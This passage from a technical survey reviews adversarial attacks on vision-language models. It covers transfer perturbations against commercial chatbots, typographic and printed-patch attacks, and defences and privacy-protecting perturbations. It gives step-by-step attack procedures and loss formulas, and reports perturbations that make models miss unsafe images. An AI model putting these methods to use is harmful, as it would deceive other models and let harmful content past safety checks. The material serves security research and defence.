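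The poor result for colour jitter seems to conflict with *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, which relies on changes in brightness and colour to improve transfer. Its method makes five copies of the image at each step, with brightness from a quarter to four times the original. It then multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. For example, a red value of 60 becomes 144 if the brightness doubles and the red factor is 1.2.

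These changes are probably much stronger than ordinary colour jitter, and the method averages the gradients from all five copies. It also matches local parts of the two pictures in its loss. Colour changes may therefore help when added to local matching, even if they replace it poorly.

### Why successive crops disagree

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), including part of the same team, later found that the directions of M-Attack's gradients are nearly unrelated from one step to the next. They compared the gradients from successive crops in the region that both crops contain. The cosine similarity, which would be 1 if the gradients pointed the same way, was almost zero throughout the optimisation.

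A small shift in the crop sends the gradient in a new direction, partly because the encoder divides the image into a fixed grid. The shift changes which pixels fall into each square, which alters how the squares influence each other. The gradients also have sharp spikes, which no longer line up after a shift of a few pixels. Even with the target fixed, the similarity between two crops' gradients fell below 0.1 once their overlap was less than 80% of their combined area. ResNet-50, which has no such grid, gave much more stable gradients.

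The second cause is the target crop, which changes the goal, whereas cropping the photo changes which pixels the step updates. One crop of the cake picture might contain the child's face and the next mostly the tablecloth.

M-Attack works despite this, presumably because a small shared part of the gradient adds up over 300 steps while the rest largely cancels. M-Attack-V2 tries to isolate that shared part. It averages the gradients of ten crops at every step, and it replaces the heavily cropped target with a mildly altered target and two similar pictures from a photo collection. With $y_0$ for the target's embedding, $y_1,\dots,y_P$ for those of the $P$ similar pictures and $\mathcal{L}$ for a loss that falls as two embeddings get closer, it minimises:

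$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(c_k(x+\delta)),\,y_0\big)+\frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathcal{L}\big(f(c_k(x+\delta)),\,y_p\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the similar pictures count. M-Attack-V2 also keeps a running average of past gradients and adds a fourth version of CLIP.

Zhao and colleagues derive how much the averaging can help. If a single crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the crop-specific parts have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, then:

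$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k\Big)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

If the gradients from ten crops are uncorrelated, averaging them reduces the variance to at most a tenth of its single-crop value. If their correlation is 0.1, the bound is 0.19 for ten crops and 0.11 for a hundred, so using ten times as many crops lowers the bound by less than half. In practice, M-Attack-V2 raised the similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2.

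The ablations support the diagnosis. Using one crop per step instead of ten lowered the success rate from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna. Removing the similar pictures as well lowered it to 49% on Astra and 32% on Luna. The running average helped on Luna but not on Astra.

### Results on newer models

Zhao and colleagues' revised paper covers six commercial models from 2026. The table gives success rates at 16/255 with the 0.3 threshold on 100 photo-target pairs. The last column shows how often M-Attack-V2 conveyed every keyword.

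| Victim | AnyAttack | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22% | 24% | 76% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31% | 85% | 97% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 49% | 95% | 98% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 88% | 95% | 35% |

Newer models aren't consistently harder to attack. M-Attack does far worse on the GPT-6 models than it did on GPT-4o, but Claude has gone from the hardest of the three families to one of the easiest. The judge model changed between the two papers, so small differences mean little, but the change is unlikely to explain a rise as large as Claude's, from 29% to 85%.

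Individual figures in the table are uncertain. The same paper reports two different success rates for M-Attack-V2 on each of two models, apparently with the same settings. They are 60% and 68% on GPT-6 Astra, and 76% and 58% on GPT-6 Luna. A success rate near 60% on 100 pairs has a standard error of about five points, and commercial models don't always give the same reply to the same image.

A larger run, on 1,000 pairs, is more reliable but left out Claude Sonnet 5.5. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 53% of pairs against GPT-6 Astra (28% for plain M-Attack), 52% against GPT-6.1 Sol (26%), 61% against GPT-6 Luna (32%), 97% against Grok 4.7 (87%) and 88% against Gemini 3.8 Flash (72%).

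M-Attack-V2 still succeeds less often with a smaller perturbation budget. At 8/255, it succeeded 44% to 51% of the time on the three GPT-6 models, 69% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98% on Grok 4.7. At 4/255, it succeeded 57% of the time on Grok but at most 20% on the other four models. This test didn't include Claude Sonnet 5.5 either.

The larger budget also makes the perturbation easier to notice. Zhao and colleagues asked people to pick out altered images. At 16/255, people spotted 42% of M-Attack-V2's images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they spotted 27% and wrongly flagged 7%. People who aren't looking for a perturbation would presumably notice fewer. The main tests used only small photos (224 by 224 pixels), so the results may not carry over directly to full-size ones.

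### Do commercial models share an encoder with the surrogates?

Companies don't disclose their vision encoders, so outsiders can't tell whether these results show same-encoder or unseen-encoder transfer. A 97% success rate on Claude Sonnet 5.5 could mean that cropping produces perturbations that work on very different encoders, or that Claude's encoder resembles CLIP.

Zhao and colleagues used one version of CLIP to make perturbations, then measured how similar the altered images were to their targets in other open encoders. The similarity was 0.27 to 0.53 in other versions of CLIP, but only 0.13 to 0.21 in three versions of DINOv2, which were trained without captions.

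Adding DINOv2 and a small open VLM, InternVL3-1B, to the surrogate models raised M-Attack-V2's success rate from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. These gains would fit the idea that the two GPT models' encoders differ more from CLIP than the encoders of easier targets do. But more varied surrogates might help against any model on which the attack still has room to improve.

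### Matching several pictures and several layers

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to overfitting in *SGHA-Attack*. They argue that a single target picture shows only one version of an idea, and that matching only the encoder's final output ignores everything that happens inside it.

Their method starts from a written target, such as "a man flies his kite in a grassy park". An image generator draws several versions of the scene, and the attack keeps the five that best fit the text according to the surrogate. With $a_k$ for these pictures and $w_k$ for weights that favour better fits, part of the loss is:

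$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}}=1-\sum_{k=1}^{5}w_k\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(a_k)\big)$$

Other terms match the altered photo to the same five pictures at several layers of the encoder, and to the written target at the corresponding layers of the text encoder.

For commercial models, Wang and colleagues built these losses into M-Attack's framework. At 16/255 they compared the result with plain M-Attack on 100 pairs:

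| Victim | M-Attack | With SGHA-Attack's losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 45% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 7% | 26% |

M-Attack scores far lower here than in its own paper because Wang and colleagues use a written target and a different judging procedure. At 8/255, even the combined attack reached only 20%, 8% and 3%.

Zhao and colleagues later got very different results. SGHA-Attack succeeded only 1% to 4% of the time on the six newer models in the previous table. The original set of generated pictures wasn't public, so they used the target picture alone, as the official code allows. They also ran SGHA-Attack's own objective, apparently without M-Attack's cropping. Their test therefore suggests that the extra losses can't replace cropping, though they might still help when combined with it.

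But cropping doesn't always help. On six open VLMs at 8/255, Wang and colleagues found that M-Attack did worse than plain image matching on most of them. On BLIP-2, for example, M-Attack succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 82.8% for plain matching. They adapt their settings to the larger encoders that several of these VLMs use, so the surrogate may have been close to the victim's encoder. If so, overfitting to the surrogate would be an advantage, and cropping would only make the optimisation harder.

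### A retest by another team

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, retested several earlier attacks alongside their own, O-Attack. They used 1,000 photos, a budget of 16/255 and a stricter threshold of 0.5. Here are their results for four of the ten models that they class as frontier commercial models, with the average over all ten:

| Victim | AnyAttack | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
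|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 1.4% | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 1.7% | 38.2% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.5% | 37.6% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Average of ten | 2.1% | 36.2% | 65.5% | 77.1% |

This supports the claim that M-Attack-V2 improves on M-Attack, since Nie and colleagues had no stake in either method. AnyAttack almost never succeeds under the stricter threshold. The average includes some models with public weights, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, but the attack never used those weights.

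O-Attack uses the same three surrogates as M-Attack and also takes random crops. At each step it also switches off a random part of each encoder (dropout), which gives a slightly different model each time, much as an augmentation does. It matches several late layers instead of only the last, compares the image with written descriptions, and penalises perturbations that work much better on some surrogates or crops than on others. On six of the commercial models, removing the dropout lowered average success from 81.4% to 71.2%, so dropout helps even when the attack already uses random crops.

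The perturbation budget affects success here too. At 8/255, average success on the same six models was 47.7% for O-Attack, 33.2% for M-Attack-V2 and 12.2% for M-Attack.

The highest success rates reported elsewhere are harder to interpret. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One version of its method never queries the commercial model, but another uses the model's replies to find weak areas of the picture, so it is not a pure transfer attack. The 97% is also the maximum over several tests, which is a poor guide to the typical result.

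### Other questions and more reasoning

Most of these tests ask for a description, but people also ask chatbots about details. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models*, designed an attack to transfer across models and prompts together. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Their attack separates the image into adversarial and benign patterns. It then makes the model's output depend more on the adversarial patterns and less on the benign ones:

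$$\max_{\delta}\ I(\text{output};\,\text{adversarial patterns})-I(\text{output};\,\text{benign patterns})$$

This is a simplified form, because Cai and colleagues estimate mutual information, which is hard to calculate directly. The idea is more general than pulling an embedding towards one picture, since a reply that no longer depends on the original content should be wrong for any question. They report strong transfer across various VLMs and prompts.

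Nie and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer across prompts on commercial models. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 ordinary questions about the original content of altered photos. Average accuracy was 60.7% on clean photos, 29.3% after M-Attack, 24.1% after M-Attack-V2 and 16.1% after O-Attack. None of these attacks optimises for a particular question, so changing the encoder's output for an image is enough to cause errors on many kinds of question.

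More reasoning didn't reliably protect the models from these attacks. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on GPT-5 at three effort levels. It also reached 98% on o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image as it reasons. In one case, o3 inspected a suspicious area in the centre of the picture and still gave an answer close to the attack's target.

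The same perturbations can make a model miss harmful content. When Nie and colleagues asked models to check unsafe images, GPT-5.5 caught an average of 76.3% of them unaltered, but only 9.1% after O-Attack. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 65.7% and 1.0%. By contrast, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that images optimised to make a model stop refusing requests tend to overfit their surrogate model and transfer poorly.

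## What changes when the words or patches stay visible?

Typographic augmentation and visible typographic attacks both put words on pictures, but augmentation leaves no words in the finished image. In a visible typographic attack, a readable word stays in the picture and misleads the model by itself. The attacker only has to write the word, and needs no gradients or surrogate model. The attacker has to optimise a visible adversarial patch, as in attacks that use augmentation, but can then print it and stick it on a wall.

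### How researchers found that CLIP reads

OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021. According to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021), CLIP's developer Alec Radford noticed that it was learning to read and suggested attacking it with text, and his colleague Chelsea Voss confirmed that such attacks worked.

The best-known example is an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod. The news site The Decoder reported that CLIP also classified a dog as a pizza when the image included the word "pizza". OpenAI pointed out that earlier physical attacks relied on specially computed patterns, while the iPod attack needed only pen and paper.

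The researchers traced the effect to individual neurons in CLIP's vision encoder that respond to an idea in any form. One neuron responds to a photo of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so printing dollar signs over a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also describes an experiment in which the researchers ran pictures of single words through CLIP's encoder and subtracted the average vector to remove what all such pictures share. The nearest neighbours of "Xbox" then included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation", so the encoder had captured the word's meaning as well as its shape. CLIP could also recognise Arabic or Chinese script, but the researchers found no case where it captured the meaning of a word outside the Latin alphabet.

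CLIP probably learned to read because of how it was trained. It was rewarded for matching pictures to their captions, and reading helps with that because captions of book covers, shop fronts and product boxes often repeat the words in the picture. This training does little to make CLIP distinguish the word "iPod" from an actual iPod. CLIP also reduces the whole picture to one vector before comparing it with text, which discards most of the information about what was where. If the only labels it can choose from are "apple" and "iPod", it has no label for an apple with a note on it.

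### Size, opacity and position

The team behind typographic augmentation also studied visible words. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, printed the name of a wrong category on 500 photos and asked two VLMs to pick the object from a list of options. They varied the size, opacity, colour and position of the word, but not the typeface. These are some of the accuracies:

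| Printed word | LLaVA-v1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 3 pixels | 81.2% | 97.6% |
| 9 pixels | 47.6% | 94.8% |
| 15 pixels | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| 20% opacity | 97.6% | 94.8% |
| 40% opacity | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| 60% opacity | 50.8% | 80.8% |
| 100% opacity | 39.6% | 61.6% |

Larger and more solid words did more damage, but LLaVA was vulnerable to words that hardly affected InstructBLIP. One possible reason is InstructBLIP's lower input resolution, which may make small letters illegible. If so, newer models with higher input resolution could be vulnerable to smaller words.

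LLaVA's accuracy was about 60% with the word in a corner and 39% with it near the centre. Position changed InstructBLIP's accuracy by only a few points. The word lowered both models' accuracy whatever its colour.

The team then kept the strongest settings and added questions about colours, counting and common sense. Across the four tasks, the word lowered LLaVA's accuracy by an average of 42.3 points and InstructBLIP's by 27.1.

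### What fuller prompts can do

Cheng and colleagues noticed that LLaVA could often tell the object and the word apart when asked, although CLIP misclassified the same picture. They concluded that the encoder's output contains both, and that the text it is compared with determines which one the model predicts. To test this on CLIP, they added options such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". That raised accuracy by 30% on a smaller version of CLIP and by 58% on a larger one. The defence is awkward, however, because whoever writes the options must know the misleading word in advance.

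For LLaVA, they changed the instructions instead:

| Instruction | Accuracy lost to the printed word |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 42.3 points |
| Focus on visual aspects, then answer | 31.6 points |
| Describe the picture in detail first | 19.7 points |
| Describe it, then add missed details | 18.2 points |
| The same, ignoring printed text | 13.9 points |

Describing the picture first probably helps because the model can then refer to its own description of the object when it answers. But these results come from one old model and a crude attack. The benefits were much smaller in a later test of a similar idea, in which the model first inspects the picture for suspicious text.

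### SCAM: handwritten notes in real photos

Words added digitally to a photo might not affect models the way real-world writing does. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, therefore built a dataset of 1,162 photos, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Nine people took the photos with different phones. The dataset covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words, including some that matter for driving, such as "no left turn".

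Each photo has two copies. In one, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note, and in the other they replaced it with the same word in a standard font. Every model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50%. Here are the results for two image-text matching models and six VLMs:

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten | Printed digitally |
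|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Across 99 image-text matching models, handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. CLIP ViT-L/14 did worse than guessing, which means it usually matched the image to the written word instead of the object.

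Both LLaVA models use that same version of CLIP as their encoder, yet they scored 58.0% and 84.9%. This supports the idea that the object is still present in the encoder's output and that a better language model can recover it. LLaVA also receives a vector for each square of the picture, so it doesn't depend on CLIP's single summary vector. But a larger language model doesn't always do better, as Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4-billion-parameter version (58.1%).

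Digital words were a reasonable substitute for handwritten ones. For image-text matching models that did well on the covered photos, the digital and handwritten versions had the same outcome on about 85% of photos. When the outcomes differed, the attack usually worked only with the digital word, so tests with digital words may slightly overstate the danger for these models.

SCAM also provides some evidence that models learn to read from the captions in their training data. It compared models with the same architecture but different training data. The model trained on an unfiltered collection of web images scored 88.7% on the handwritten photos, while the one trained on a selection apparently made with CLIP scored only 71.2%. Such a filter keeps pictures that CLIP matches well to their captions, which would tend to include pictures with their captions printed on them. The comparison doesn't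 include these models' accuracy on the covered photos, so some may resist the attack simply because they learned less from their data.

### Are current models still vulnerable?

Good models now make few mistakes on SCAM's simple notes. In *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini scored 99% on both the handwritten and digital versions, but only 54.8% on a harder benchmark where a VLM composes misleading text for each picture. Three open VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 4.5% and 17.1% on the harder benchmark.

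How often these attacks work also depends heavily on the type of question. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added misleading on-screen text to videos. When the task was to name an object, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the attacker's answer 2.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.5%. On multiple-choice questions about what happens in a video, the rates were 56.7% and 41.0%, compared with about 10% without an attack.

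Those questions are harder. Gemini 3.7 Flash answers only 69% of them correctly on unaltered videos, compared with 97% of the object questions. A model is probably more likely to adopt an answer written on the screen when it is unsure of the correct one. So if a model still identifies an apple correctly despite a false label, that is weak evidence that it will resist false text in general.

### Patches that survive a camera

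A visible patch doesn't have to contain words. Liu, Chen and Hu, in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, optimise a small natural-looking picture, such as a dog, so that a VLM gives a chosen reply when the picture is in view. With $q$ for the original patch, $\Delta$ for the changes to it and $m$ for a mask that marks its place in the photo $x$, the attacked image is:

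$$x_{\text{adv}}=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot(q+\Delta)$$

This formula is the same as the one for patch insertion, except that the patch stays in the finished image and the attacker optimises only the changes inside it, which are limited to 16/255.

The method doesn't use a surrogate. It sends queries to the victim model and learns from the replies:

1. Place the patch in the photo, usually at 128 by 128 pixels.
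2. Try many slight random changes to the patch and query the model with each version.
3. Give a change a score of +1 if the reply's similarity to the target text is above 0.55, and −1 if not.
4. Average the changes, weighted by these scores, and move the patch in that direction.
5. Repeat, using up to 10,000 queries in total.

The average is informative only if some changes pass the threshold and others fail. If every reply is far from the target, all the scores are −1 and the average is random noise, so the first few steps may depend heavily on luck.

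Two more terms in the objective make the patch less noticeable. One increases the statistical dependence between the patch and the areas around it, and the other keeps the patch's coarse and fine detail similar to the photo's.

A printed patch also has to work from different angles and in different light, so the method simulates these conditions at each step. It changes the brightness and saturation, rotates the patch by up to 30 degrees, scales it by up to 15% and bends it slightly, as cloth would bend on a moving person. It also moves the background to imitate camera motion, then blends the patch back in. If $T$ is this random simulation, $F$ the VLM, $p$ the prompt, $y^{*}$ the target text and $g$ a model that turns text into a vector, the main loss is:

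$$2-\cos\big(g(F(x_{\text{adv}},p)),\,g(y^{*})\big)-\cos\big(g(F(T(x_{\text{adv}}),p)),\,g(y^{*})\big)$$

This is also augmentation, similar to how Athalye and colleagues made their 3D-printed turtle. Here the variation simulates the differences between a digital file and a photograph of a printed patch, rather than the differences between models, as it does in a transfer attack.

When the target reply was "I don't know", the four attacked models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2) gave exactly that reply to 85–88% of digital images from the COCO dataset. They also gave it to 72–76% of 100 photos of printed patches, so most of the effect survived printing and photographing.

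The simulation also seems to help against defences that randomly transform the incoming image. On LLaVA-1.5, such a defence lowered the patch's success rate from 87.5% to 82.5%, and lowered the success rate of CroPA, the cross-prompt attack, from 74.6% to 65.8%. The two attacks differ in many other ways, so the simulation may not fully explain why the patch's success rate fell less.

Liu, Chen and Hu didn't test transfer between models, because they optimised each patch by querying the same model they tested it on. An attacker can use this approach on a closed model without a surrogate, but has to send the model thousands of queries, which costs money and might attract attention. The four models tested are also old and open, so we can't infer from these results how well the method works on current commercial models.

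### Editing the text out

People often ask VLMs to read signs, labels and receipts, so a defence against misleading words can't make the model ignore all text in pictures. It has to stop a false label on an apple from changing the model's answer while still letting the model read a real label on a medicine bottle.

QuISE tries to do this by editing the picture. Lu, Yin and Huang first altered the attack text in 600 pictures and measured how accurately two VLMs answered. Blurring, rotating or changing the font of the text raised average accuracy only from 57.1% to 64.6%. Replacing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean pictures. In another test, they found that text affected the answer mainly when it was relevant to the question. For example, if someone asks what colour a cloth is, the word "red" is more likely to change the answer than an unrelated word.

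QuISE therefore replaces words instead of deleting them:

1. The VLM reads the text in the picture, and a separate text-recognition program locates it.
2. The VLM picks out any text that could affect the answer to this question.
3. For each piece of text, QuISE chooses two different replacements that have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
4. It makes two edited pictures, one with each set of replacements, and asks the VLM the question about both.
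5. If the two answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original picture.

The last step is meant to preserve answers to questions that legitimately depend on text in the image. If the question is about the price on a label, the two edited pictures show different, unrelated words, so their answers should differ and the original answer is kept.

These are the average accuracies over 8,558 attacked pictures from three benchmarks:

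| Model | No defence | Inspect text first | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% |

QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused, and spoiled only about 1% of the answers that were right despite the attack. The prompt-based defence (middle column), which asks the model to look for suspicious text before it answers, corrected at most 29% of the errors and made GPT-4.1-mini slightly worse overall.

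With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its normal score on two tests where the answer is in the picture's text. Some of the edited pairs must have led to the same wrong answer, perhaps because the model guessed from the rest of the scene. With a single edit and no agreement check, it kept just 40%. Deleting the text gave slightly higher accuracy than QuISE against attacks, but the three open models kept 37 to 42 points less of their reading scores.

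QuISE turned none of 9,006 predictions from right to wrong, but this result covers only pictures where the question didn't depend on text. QuISE also needs several extra queries whenever it finds text that might matter. These limitations would be much easier to accept in an app that identifies plants than in one that reads receipts.

### Switching off the parts that read

The other approach changes the model instead of the picture. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) look for the attention heads in a vision encoder that concentrate on text. An attention head is a small component that controls how much information the encoder takes from each square of the picture.

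They print random words in the margins of 1,280 images, so they know which squares contain text. They then draw many random directions $u$ in the space of each head's output, hoping that some will line up with the idea of written text. For a direction $u$, the contribution of square $j$ to the output at position $i$ is:

$$A_{ij}\big(V_j(u)-F_i(u)\big)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight on the square, $V_j(u)$ is how strongly the square's content points along $u$, and $F_i(u)$ is the attention-weighted average over all squares. A square scores high if the head attends to it and it contains more of $u$ than the average. Each head's final score compares the average positive contribution of text squares with that of the other squares. If these averages are 0.03 and 0.01, the score is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75.

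The method flags heads that score well above the rest of their layer. In one large version of CLIP, it flagged 15 heads at the default threshold. The search takes less than a minute on one data-centre GPU and requires no training. In CLIP, the method then stops these heads from passing information from the squares to the summary vector. In a VLM, it sets their output to zero.

This raised CLIP's accuracy on RTA-100, a benchmark of pictures with misleading text, from 55.1% to 71.7%, averaged over five versions of the model. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell only from 81.5% to 81.0%.

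Across seven VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, accuracy on attacked pictures rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 points. The abstract calls these gains "substantial", but they are tiny. One likely reason they are so small is that a VLM's language model receives vectors for every square, so the word can still reach it through the heads that remain.

Accuracy on clean questions changed by −0.3 to +0.6 points, so the method does little harm there either. But Liu, Ye and colleagues report no separate test of reading, though their benchmark for VLMs, RIO-Bench, also measures whether models can still read useful text in a scene. Heads that concentrate on text presumably also help models read signs and labels, so a stronger version of this defence might well do more harm than QuISE does.

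## Can the same perturbations keep a private image from being read?

A perturbation can fairly reliably stop a VLM from reading a photo if the photo's owner can run that VLM while computing the perturbation. Against other models, including commercial ones, the protection is partial and sometimes barely better than random noise.

### What an owner can aim for

The owner can try to make the model give a fixed reply such as "unknown", a wrong description, or a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that request."

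A fixed reply reveals nothing about the image, but attacks that force exact words transfer poorly between models. A wrong description is easier to get, though it may include some correct details and could mislead honest users, such as a blind person who relies on a model to describe friends' photos. Models already trained to decline some requests produce refusals readily, but refusals are conspicuous, so someone scanning thousands of photos could set the refused ones aside for closer inspection.

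Researchers measure success at these goals by counting fixed replies or refusals, or by comparing the model's description with the photo or with its earlier description. A more direct test is how often the model still gives a particular private fact, such as a person's age or the city where the photo was taken.

### The 2024 test of "unknown"

Cheng and colleagues tested the target "unknown" on the eight victims that share InstructBLIP's vision encoder, with a budget of 16/255. They scored the replies with CLIPScore, where lower is better for the owner. These are the averages over the eight victims:

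| Augmentation | CLIPScore |
|---|---|
| Clean photos, no perturbation | 25.6 |
| Random resizing and padding (DIM) | 21.5 |
| TIM | 21.3 |
| None | 18.0 |
| Printed words | 16.1 |
| Brightness changes | 16.1 |
| Pasted patches | 15.7 |

Printed words and pasted patches each improved protection by about two points over the plain perturbation. Brightness changes did as well as printed words, though they add no content to the picture. DIM and TIM protected images less well than no augmentation, even though DIM nearly doubled the success rate when the target was "suicide". An image owner therefore can't choose an augmentation based on how well it works in attacks that target harmful words.

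The surrogate's own replies, nearly all of which contained "unknown", scored about 12. The plain perturbation therefore moves the score a little over halfway from that of a normal description to that of a reply with no information, and printed words move it about 70% of the way.

The victim models rarely gave the target reply. In the first version of the paper, printed words raised the share of replies containing "unknown" from 1.7% to 12.0% on BLIP-2 (OPT-6.7B), from 1.0% to 10.0% on MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2-7B) and from 8.6% to 16.3% on InstructBLIP-13B. Most of the other replies must have been wrong or vague descriptions.

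Varying the prompt during the optimisation protected the photos at least as well as printing words. These are average CLIPScores for the same three victims, from the first version of the paper:

| | One prompt | 85 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No words | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| Printed words | 16.1 | 15.6 |

Printed words added nothing once the prompt varied. Three victim models are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the two kinds of variation overlap.

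An owner also has to protect against models with different encoders, which weakens the protection. Adding LLaVA as a second surrogate, with the printed words kept, raised CLIPScore from 15.5 to 19.6 on BLIP-2 and from 16.0 to 21.2 on InstructBLIP-13B. InstructBLIP-13B scores 25.8 on clean photos, so the second surrogate reversed just over half of the original drop. LLaVA models were hard to protect against even when LLaVA was the only surrogate. Printed words then left their scores at 20.7 to 21.9, compared with about 27.5 for clean photos.

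None of these scores measures whether the replies still revealed private details, because CLIPScore mostly reflects a reply's general subject. The photos were also everyday scenes not chosen for their private content, and every prompt asked for a description.

### Training for refusals

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leave My Images Alone*, address the problem of unknown questions directly. Their method, ImageProtector, optimises an image so that a model refuses to answer whatever the user asks:

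1. A language model writes a list of questions that a snooper might ask about the photo.
2. ImageProtector picks one of ten refusal sentences at random as the target.
3. At each step it draws a few of the questions and computes how unlikely the refusal is as an answer to them.
4. It moves the pixels by a small signed step that makes the refusal more likely, and clips the result to the budget.

With $\mathcal{M}$ for the models the owner wants to protect against, $\mathcal{Q}$ for the questions and $R$ for the refusal, the objective is:

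$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|\,|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\ \sum_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}-\log p_M\big(R\mid x+\delta,\,q\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon$$

The probability of the whole refusal is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If a refusal has ten pieces and the model gives each a 90% chance, the whole refusal has only a 35% chance, so the optimisation has to make every piece nearly certain. The perturbation budget is 8/255, half of what Cheng and colleagues used. Larger budgets did slightly worse, apparently because the perturbation overfitted the listed questions.

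Shao and colleagues tested ImageProtector on six open VLMs and four datasets, with three levels of knowledge about what the snooper will ask. The times are for LLaVA-1.5:

| What the owner can predict | Questions used | Refusals, questions about the photo | Refusals, unrelated questions | GPU time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | 95% | 94% | 10 minutes |
| The topic | 10 | 91% | 90% | 46 minutes |
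| Nothing | 50 | 86% | 84% | 46 minutes |

These rates are far higher than any in the "unknown" test, but the comparison is unfair because ImageProtector is tested on the same model it optimises on. When Cheng and colleagues did the same with InstructBLIP, it also answered "unknown" more than 90% of the time.

When the model doesn't refuse, it usually answers wrongly. LLaVA's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 92% to about 3%, although it refused only 88% of them when the owner couldn't predict the questions. The results were weakest for text in photos, which is a problem for owners because names, addresses and card numbers are all text. On TextVQA, a dataset of questions about such text, the average refusal rate was 80% when the owner didn't know the questions, compared with 90% on photos of celebrities' faces.

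Repeating a question also helps someone trying to read a private image. When Shao and colleagues asked the same question over several rounds of one conversation, the refusal rate in the hardest setting fell from 88% to about 70%.

Protecting images this way takes a lot of computing time for ordinary users. At 46 minutes per photo, a 200-photo album would take more than six days on one GPU. Protecting against several models at once takes longer, with up to 4,500 steps per image. In a trial with three models and only ten image-question pairs, the refusal rates were 90%, 80% and 80%.

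ImageProtector needs the weights of every model in $\mathcal{M}$. Shao and colleagues defend this by arguing that open models make mass scanning cheap, whereas companies can detect and limit bulk requests to their own models. They leave closed models to future work. The method varies the questions during optimisation but never the image, so it includes nothing designed to make the perturbation work on a different vision encoder.

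### Does it work on models the owner can't access?

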